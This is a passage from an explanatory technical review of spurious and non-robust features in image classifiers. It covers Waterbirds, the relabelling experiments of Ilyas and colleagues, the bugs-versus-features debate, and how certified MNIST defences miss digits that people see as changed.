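Removing the input lowered accuracy by one percentage point overall, but accuracy rose by 26 points for people with only earrings, where the correlation breaks, and fell by 11 points for people with both, where it holds. Whether removal is worthwhile therefore depends on whom the system will serve and which errors matter most. Removal can also have side effects. When Khani and Liang removed a different spurious input, hair colour, the network became more sensitive to the earrings.

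Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered. Khani and Liang had the network that used the earrings label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without the earrings input on those labels as well. Its accuracy was 83.2% overall and 58.7% for people with only earrings, which preserved nearly all of that group's gain. This fits their diagnosis that the loss comes from too little data. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog describes two other causes, which need different remedies: removing the spurious feature may also damage the core features, or the core features may be too noisy to determine the answer, as in a blurred photograph.

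### When the background is evidence

The blurred photograph raises a different objection, because its background may be the best evidence available. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contextual Reliability* that many features are reliable in some contexts and spurious in others. Their main example is a self-driving car with another car in the next lane. If the neighbour runs a red light, the self-driving car should not follow. If the neighbour brakes at a pedestrian crossing, it may be stopping for someone the self-driving car can't see, so the self-driving car should stop too. A model that always ignored the neighbour or always copied it would therefore be dangerous.

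Ghosal and colleagues made the same point with Waterbirds by blurring and randomly cropping the bird in 5% of the images. They measured accuracy on the combination of group and image quality where each method did worst. Ordinary training got 67%, and group DRO, which is designed to protect the worst group, got only 60%. When they labeled the altered images so that group DRO could treat them as separate groups, it reached 73%.

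Whether a model should ignore the background depends on where it will be used. In the test set of Sagawa and colleagues, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background doesn't help identify the bird, even when the bird is blurred. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the background remains a good clue when the bird is unclear. That is plausible for a camera on a coast, because gulls live near water, but it would be wrong for pictures from zoos and aviaries. A training method therefore depends on someone specifying which case applies.

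Ghosal and colleagues propose to get this information from people, who mark which features matter in each of a fraction of the training examples. A first model learns to predict these marks, and a second model learns the task while random changes make the unmarked features useless. With marks on 10% of the damaged Waterbirds images, the method reached 72.8%, about as good as group DRO with full information. They also tested it on recordings of real traffic from the company Waymo, where the task was to predict a vehicle's path and people had marked which other road users a driver could ignore. On test scenes with the ignorable road users deleted, the average error in the predicted position fell from 0.817 to 0.774, about 5%, although the first model was right about which road users mattered only 84.9% of the time.

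## CIFAR-10 images whose labels look wrong: features that predict well but break easily

Unlike the background in a Waterbirds picture, some patterns that classifiers learn are invisible to people, and a small attack can often reverse them. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks. An ordinary network labels about 95% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but an attacker can reduce that to zero with changes too faint to notice. These changes might exploit a bug, meaning an accident of that particular network, or they might alter a non-robust feature, meaning a faint pattern that does predict the class. To find out which, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but not the training procedure.

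### Images rebuilt from robust features

They first tried to build a training set that contains only the features a robust network uses. They took an adversarially trained network and wrote $g(x)$ for the numbers in its second-to-last layer, which are all that its final decision depends on. For each training image $x$, they looked for a new image $x_r$ with nearly the same numbers:

$$\min_{x_r} \; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2 .$$

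The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a training image $x$, say of a frog, and compute $g(x)$.
2. Pick another training image at random, perhaps of a truck, as the starting point for $x_r$.
3. Change the pixels of $x_r$ to bring $g(x_r)$ closer to $g(x)$, in 1,000 small steps.
4. Add $x_r$ to the new training set with the label "frog".

Features of the truck picture that the robust network ignores may remain in $x_r$, but they don't predict the label "frog" because the truck was chosen independently of the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

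| Training | Accuracy without attack | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without any attacks, yet it withstood the smaller attack on about half the test images. So the vulnerability depends partly on the data, not only on the training procedure. This network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and researchers have since disagreed about the reason.

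### Images relabelled after an attack

For the second construction, Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary trained classifier $C$ and chose a wrong class $t$ for each training image $x$. They then searched for the nearby image that $C$ most strongly assigns to that class:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; L_C(x', t),$$

where $L_C$ is the loss of $C$ and ε is 0.5. A picture of a cat still looks like the same cat afterwards, but it goes into the new training set as a "deer". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled.

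They chose $t$ in two ways. In the random variant, $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so the visible content of a picture is almost useless for predicting its new label. In the deterministic variant, every class takes the label of the next one, so all cats become "deer" and all deer become "dogs". The visible content then predicts the new label, but a network that learned from it would label every ordinary photograph of a cat "deer".

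New networks trained on these sets reached the following accuracies on unaltered images with their true labels. Restricted ImageNet is a part of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

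Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is more informative because that network could have fitted its training labels using visible shapes alone, in which case it would have given test images the shifted labels. It did so for only 16.2% of them. The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations. The new network then gave the true label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Perturbations this small rarely change a robust network's prediction, so they added no strong fragile pattern for the new network to learn.

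Later work has replicated the result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy of 62.0% with random relabelling and 33.4% with deterministic relabelling. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the random variant on five sets of medical images. The network reached 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

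### Non-robust does not mean spurious

An attacker can reverse these features with an imperceptible change, yet a network can use them to classify new photographs. This works even on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, where the deterministic network of Ilyas and colleagues got 44% accuracy and the random one got 55%.

Calling a feature non-robust is therefore different from calling it spurious. The CIFAR-10 patterns are non-robust, but the relabelling experiment doesn't show whether they are also spurious. Some may be real features of the animal, such as fine details of fur or feathers. Others may be traces of how people took or stored the pictures of one class. Both kinds would also predict the labels in a test set from the same source, so good test accuracy shows only that the patterns are not accidents of the particular training images.

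Changing the data could separate the two cases. Mouton and colleagues tried this by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks, first on clean medical images and then on versions with noise, blur, altered contrast or heavy compression.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
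| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The non-robust features helped on clean images, but on corrupted images the networks that mostly did without them performed better on four of the five datasets, all except PneumoniaMNIST. This is a good practical reason to avoid non-robust features where image quality varies. But it doesn't make them spurious, because blur and compression destroy all fine detail, including detail that belongs to the diseased tissue. Images from an independent source would better test whether the features are spurious, since such images should still show the tissue's texture but might not contain accidental traces of the original source. Mouton and colleagues list such data as a next step.

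### A theorem on accuracy and robustness

If fragile features predict well, a classifier that gives them up should lose accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that in some tasks no classifier can avoid this loss. In their toy task, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

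The first number predicts the label fairly reliably. Each of the others is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is a tiny distance η from zero and has the same sign as the label.

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, one weak number has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker can shift every number by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$, they can move the centre of each weak number from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same attack moves the first number from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

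The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an ℓ∞ attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

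Under the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct $x_1$ and weak numbers that point to the wrong class. Identical inputs also occur naturally, in the 5% of cases where $x_1$ is wrong and the weak numbers are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can err on only one of those five percentage points, so it can follow $x_1$ on at most a fifth of such inputs. Under attack, following $x_1$ is correct, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which gives the 19% figure. More training data would not help, because the attacked inputs are indistinguishable from the natural ones.

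The conflict disappears if $p$ is 1, because a classifier that uses only $x_1$ then has perfect ordinary and robust accuracy. So the theorem doesn't establish that every real task has this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy on full image datasets but could raise it when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. The proof holds whether $x_1$ is core or spurious.

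### Are adversarial examples bugs or features?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected to the relabelling experiment, suspecting that the random set still contained some useful robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it useless, but an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly, and a network can learn from that rise. Goh trained a linear classifier on only the robust features of the random set and got 23.5% test accuracy, so robust features can account for a good part of the random result, perhaps more than this simple classifier detected. The same test on the deterministic set gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection doesn't undermine the deterministic result.

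In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) left out the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images still reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, and that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

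Learning from labels that look wrong is therefore not, by itself, evidence of non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the original team, reply that the first network passes features to the second. If the first network links green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog". The second network then learns the same link, which often works on real frogs. (A green background is a visible but spurious feature, so networks can also pass on shortcuts this way.) In the deterministic set, the visible features lead to the wrong answer, so the 43.7% accuracy still needs the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues gave.

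A sharper challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that carry no useful features. An ordinary attack changes the image $x$ step by step to lower the loss of the network $f$ on the target class $t$. Nakkiran trained ten further networks $f_i$ on the same data and lowered a combined loss:

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right].$$

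The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks at the true class $y$. Changing a feature that all the networks use would raise the second term, so the attack avoids such changes. Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic relabelling with both attacks, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
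| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack almost always fools the network it targets but almost never fools another. A network trained on the images it produces learns to match the visible shapes to the shifted labels, and learns nothing else useful. This refutes the view that every adversarial example exploits a predictive feature. Engstrom and colleagues answer that they never held that view, and that fixing bugs will not end the problem as long as ordinary attacks can exploit real features. They also argue that the failure to transfer supports their account, since two networks trained on the same data should share features but not bugs.

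In their own experiment, networks trained on the deterministic set used the fragile features more than the visible ones. This is weaker evidence, because the ordinary attack in Nakkiran's table produced the opposite preference, 23.7% against 40.4%. The strength of the preference evidently depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also gives a case where the data contain no fragile feature. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed under a change of 0.01. The ResNet was still robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels caused the weakness.

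### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues turned this distinction into a measurement. They retrain the attacked network four times from different random starting weights and average the copies' outputs, written $\tilde f$. Then they compare the average output on an image before and after the attack:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho_{y,t}},$$

where $JS$ is a standard distance between two sets of probabilities, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is its usual value for two clean images from the original and target classes. A score near 1 means the copies react as if the image had changed class, so the attack must have altered features they share. A score near 0 means the attack affected only the one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1 was:

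| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

So both sides of the 2019 dispute described a real effect. Very weak attacks succeed largely through bugs, and stronger ones almost entirely through features.

The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters shift a little, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the network's features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. A developer could therefore remove many bugs, see robustness to weak attacks improve, and still have a network that relies on the same fragile features. The measurement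 depends on retrained copies learning the same features, and any flaw they all share would count as a feature.

### Whether the features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are outside ordinary classification. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a trained classifier. They trained a classifier and three kinds of network that learn without labels: contrastive networks, which learn to give similar outputs for altered copies of one picture; masked image models, which learn to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with natural images.

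| Tiny-ImageNet, relative accuracy | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods.

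Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Their results refute the idea that a feature useful to a classifier must be useful to any learner. The results don't contradict the accuracies Ilyas and colleagues reported, which concern classifiers. They also don't settle whether the features are spurious in the sense of Waterbirds, because Li and colleagues varied the learning method, not the relation between feature and label. Learning a very faint pattern may do little to help a network fill in missing patches, even if the pattern belongs to the animal.

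Li and colleagues also tested a network trained on the rebuilt "robust" images against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Its accuracy was only 12.4% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They take this as evidence that robust data alone can't protect a network, because some of the weakness lies in the model. If so, most successful attacks on such networks might be bugs, but Crawford and colleagues found that only 9.6% of them scored below 0.1 at 8/255. At that budget, their network trained on rebuilt images had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one, and the attacks on it worked mainly through non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues infer that the rebuilt images still contain fragile patterns, from which a new network can reconstruct the robust ones. This undercuts Li and colleagues' explanation, but it also means that the first construction did not fully separate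 robust features from non-robust ones.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that another source of fragility is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05. If an attacker activates each by 0.1, the target's activation rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although no single change is large. On this account, a network can learn something useful from the relabelled images because the attack combines many individually useful features, and the fragility comes from how the network stores them.

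In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only how adversarial training affects superposition, which they had to measure indirectly, so they have not shown that superposition makes real image classifiers vulnerable to attacks. If it does, robustness would have another downside that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not cover, because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features.

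## A digit classifier certified as robust that misses a changed digit

The fragile patterns in CIFAR-10 let an attacker change a network's answer without changing the picture's true class. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the opposite error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made small changes to images so that people saw a different digit, then tested whether classifiers changed their answers too. One classifier, which had a mathematical proof of robustness, almost always kept its old answer.

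### Turning one digit into another

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For the ℓ0 norm, the aim is to change the digit by altering as few pixels as possible. Starting from, say, an 8, the researchers' program works as follows:

1. Take the training images of all other digits and make copies that are slightly rotated, shifted, slanted or resized. These changes should not affect which digit a person sees.
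2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness scale, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy each possible combination of clusters into the 8, which gives a set of candidates.
5. Use a separate network that models what digits look like to pick the most plausible candidate.

One such pair had three clusters, and so eight combinations, but only one cluster was needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Discarding unnecessary clusters halved the number of altered pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 pixels, or 3% of the image.

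Under the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel may change, but only up to a set limit. The program picks a target digit that resembles the original (for a 1, a 7 or a 4) and moves each pixel as far towards the target as the limit allows. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images for each setting. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

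| Alteration | By program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The labellers were reliable. They all gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two. The program often failed to alter digits that a person could alter successfully, so its success rates understate how many digits an attacker could change within the budget.

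### Undefended and hardened classifiers

The program makes the images without using any classifier, so the same images can test all of them. Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended ResNet-18 with five classifiers that other researchers had designed to resist attacks. Two were trained adversarially, and a third, the sparse classifier, was designed to resist attacks that change only a few pixels. The other two were ABS and Binary-ABS, a version of ABS that effectively treats each pixel as either black or white.

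The table gives two scores for each norm. The first is the usual robustness score, where the right answer is the original label. The second is agreement with people on the digits they had relabelled.

| Classifier | Usual score, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Usual score, 25 pixels | Agreement with people, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
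| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| Sparse | 8% | 19% | 45% | 38% |

The undefended network has the worst usual scores but agrees with people most often. The two classifiers with the highest usual scores at ℓ∞ 0.3 agree with people on none of the relabelled digits. The pattern is weaker for ℓ0, where Binary-ABS has the best usual score but not the lowest agreement.

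The ℓ∞ figures at 0.3 come from only 21 digits, so the undefended network agreed with people on just four more digits than ABS did. At a budget of 0.4, there were 37 relabelled digits and the gap was wider. The undefended network agreed with people on 51% of them, and the hardened ones on 8% to 27%.

Because these classifiers differ in many ways besides their robustness, Tramèr and colleagues also trained one architecture against ℓ∞ attacks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget rose, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Training also did harm at budgets where it gave little or no protection. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had a usual score of only 6% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, yet it did worse than the undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Even training budgets below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to altered digits.

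Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested their own networks on 100 hand-altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues had published, and found an effect in the same direction. Adversarial training raised the usual robustness score from 0% to 88.9% but lowered agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell much less, from 99.9% to 96.2%, so testing on unaltered digits would have given little sign of the problem.

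### What the certificate proved

A classifier that scores well against known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Some defences therefore come with a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train networks for which a computer can find such proofs quickly.

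The basic calculation replaces each number in the network with an interval. With a budget of 0.4, a pixel of brightness 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If a unit in the next layer computes $2a - b$ from two such pixels, its value must lie between 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7 and 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Repeating this through every layer gives a lower bound on the margin between the correct digit $y$ and each other digit $j$:

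$$\underline{m}_j(x, \varepsilon) \;\le\; \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[ f_y(x+\delta) - f_j(x+\delta) \right],$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for digit $j$. If all nine bounds are positive, the correct digit keeps the highest score under every permitted change. The intervals are usually too wide, because the calculation ignores how the units depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it during training with a tighter bound, which works backwards from the output.

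The verified error is the share of test images that fail this check. The paper's best MNIST network had a verified error of 12.06% at a budget of 0.4 and an error of 2.17% on unaltered digits. An attack produced errors on 9.47% of the images, so the worst-case error, measured against the original labels, was between 9.47% and 12.06%. This was an excellent result by the usual standard.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a pretrained network from this work on their altered digits. The network had a certified accuracy of at least 87% for perturbations of up to 0.4.

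| Digits altered within the certified budget | Matches the original label | Matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by program | 96% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | – | 12% |

People had relabelled 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. A network that always gave the original answer would therefore score 63% and 12%, which exactly matches the last column. The 12% score, on the hand-altered digits, is only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

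The proof correctly shows that for at least 87% of test images the network gives the original label everywhere within the budget, and the 96% is consistent with that. But treating this as accuracy under attack relies on the usual assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label. At 0.4 that assumption is false for many digits. An attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which is enough to draw a new stroke and fade an old one. (At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.) If a certified image can be changed into a different digit within the budget, the certificate guarantees that the network will misclassify the changed image.

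Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object more broadly to how researchers present certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change, but it does not show that the prediction is correct. Researchers who test on labelled images can restrict their count to correct predictions, as Zhang and colleagues did. In actual use, inputs come without labels, and an input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate.

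Their example concerns randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) - \Phi^{-1}(p_1)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Imagine a classifier that ignores its input and answers "8" with probability 0.75. If all its other answers are "3", the formula gives every image a certified radius of about 0.67σ, although the classifier is useless.

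Cullen and colleagues worry that a company that trusts its certificate will see no need for other security measures. The certificate may not cover rotated or shifted inputs, and an attacker who can see it learns where not to search. The altered digits add a different problem, because the network keeps a prediction that was correct for the original image but is wrong for the altered one, even though the altered image is inside the certified region.

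### Why no budget is right

A smaller budget would avoid the false assurance, but it would leave other errors unprotected. For an image $x$ with label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues write the size of the smallest change that produces a different digit as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\},$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the human label and $\bot$ means that the image no longer shows any digit. In one of their images, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Moving the 3 a few pixels to one side can change far more pixels and still leave a 3. If the budget is below 20 pixels, a classifier can satisfy it and still fail on the shifted 3, which is a sensitivity failure. If the budget is large enough to cover the shift, it also covers the 5, so a classifier that satisfies it must call the 5 a 3, which is an invariance failure.

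The cause is a mismatch between the norm and human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for every input $x$, every input $x_1$ with the same true label and every input $x_2$ with a different one,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

Otherwise the distance is misaligned with the oracle. The 3 and the 5 show that counting pixels is misaligned, and one might hope to find a better distance.

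A perfectly aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because either one can be used to build the other. Someone with an aligned distance for digits could keep one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, a new 3 is closer to the stored 3 than to any other stored digit, so ten examples would be enough to classify every digit correctly. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't, and this distance would be aligned.

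The lemma allows for distances that are better than ℓ∞, and for budgets that work for most images. But it means that a developer can't perfectly define a small change as a first step toward solving the classification task, because that definition would already solve the task.

### A feature that is too robust

It is still surprising that a network can ignore such changes and get nearly 98% of ordinary test digits right. One condition is that no two images with different labels are within the budget of each other, because a classifier that ignored all changes within the budget would get one of them wrong. MNIST seems to meet this condition because its makers centred and straightened the digits, and most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Even an unlimited supply of digits prepared this way might not include the altered ones.

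The other condition is that some feature predicts the labels and survives changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature, and the number of bright pixels in an 8 is their example from MNIST. In their toy task, $x_2$ is such a feature. The sign of $x_1$ is the true label, and both inputs depend on a hidden value $z$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

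$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \frac{1+1/k}{2} \\ -z & \text{with probability } \frac{1-1/k}{2}. \end{cases}$$

In the wider world, $k$ is large. With $k = 100$, for example, the second feature matches the label 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Cleaning the data removes unusual inputs. In the model, this corresponds to lowering $k$ to $1 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the second feature matches the label 99% of the time in the cleaned dataset.

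Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.6. The attacker can move $x_1$ from 0.5 to −0.1, which flips the true label. But $x_2$ can only drop from 1 to 0.4, so a classifier that uses only $x_2$ still gives the same answer. The table compares this classifier with one that uses only $x_1$. It leaves out a small share of labelling mistakes that the full model includes.

| | Uses only $x_1$ | Uses only $x_2$ |
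|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cleaned dataset | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy in the wider world | 100% | 50.5% |
| Usual robustness score, budget 0.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Usual robustness score, budget 0.6 | 0% | 99% |
| Agreement with the true label under the worst change of up to 0.6 | 100% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.4, the usual score slightly favours the correct classifier. At 0.6 the order reverses, and the classifier that is always right gets 0%, because it changes its answer when the true label changes and the score counts this as an error. Training for robustness at 0.6 would therefore select the spurious feature.

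The full model also has many weak features, like those in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Tiny changes to these features can reverse the prediction of the most accurate classifier for the cleaned dataset. The same cleaning can therefore favor non-robust features under ordinary training and overly robust ones under training with too large a perturbation budget.

### Earlier experiments without a budget

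Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of looking for changes that a network misses, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an invertible network, in which every list of outputs corresponds to exactly one image. On ImageNet, the first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, and only these determine the classification. They combined the class scores from one picture with the remaining outputs from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had exactly the class scores of the first.

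The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18, so the result wasn't due to an unusually poor network. A search on a standard ResNet-152 also produced images with very different content and nearly identical scores. However, these changes had no size limit, so they don't show that a network fails on changes within the limit for which it was supposed to be robust.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. It rewards a network for using enough information to predict the label, but not for using all the relevant information. They added one pixel to each MNIST training image, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the extra pixel. The error of their invertible network fell from 57.1% to 34.7%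 when they used a loss that also penalises class information in the outputs the classifier ignores.

A larger team that included Tramèr then studied changes within the perturbation budget. Their paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), starts with a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white. Changing pixels by just under 0.5 hardly affects it. But a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4 can become identical after rounding, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

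They also show why one kind of test can miss the failure. A classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3. It measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the dimensions, and still gets nearly every ordinary test point right. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still answers "inner". Sensitivity tests, which look for answers that change when the correct answer doesn't, find no errors on the inner sphere. On the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the visible coordinates and increase the ignored ones so that the point stays on the sphere but the classifier's answer changes. Tests for invariance miss this error because they only look for answers that stay the same when they should change.

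This 2019 version includes a first round of the digit experiment, which gives weaker evidence against hardened classifiers. Its undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits, slightly less than two of the hardened networks did, and on none of the ℓ∞ digits. In the 2020 version, those figures are 80% and 33%. The size of the gap between undefended and hardened networks therefore depends on the details of the experiment. The comparison across training budgets and the retest by Rauter and colleagues are better evidence that hardening itself does harm.

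### Attempts at a remedy

In the toy task, a developer who knows that $x_2$ is irrelevant can randomise it during training, so that the model can learn only from $x_1$. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding copies of training examples, altered in ways that should not change their labels. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts each digit, then adds ℓ∞ noise.

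As the noise budget grew, it became harder for the networks to reach a high robustness score. That is a good sign, because at large budgets a network can only score high by giving some digits a label that people would reject. The augmented networks' labels for the altered digits also matched people's labels more often, but the ones trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

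Rauter and colleagues had ten people label 500 digits that the program had altered, then mixed these digits with ordinary attacks in every round of training.

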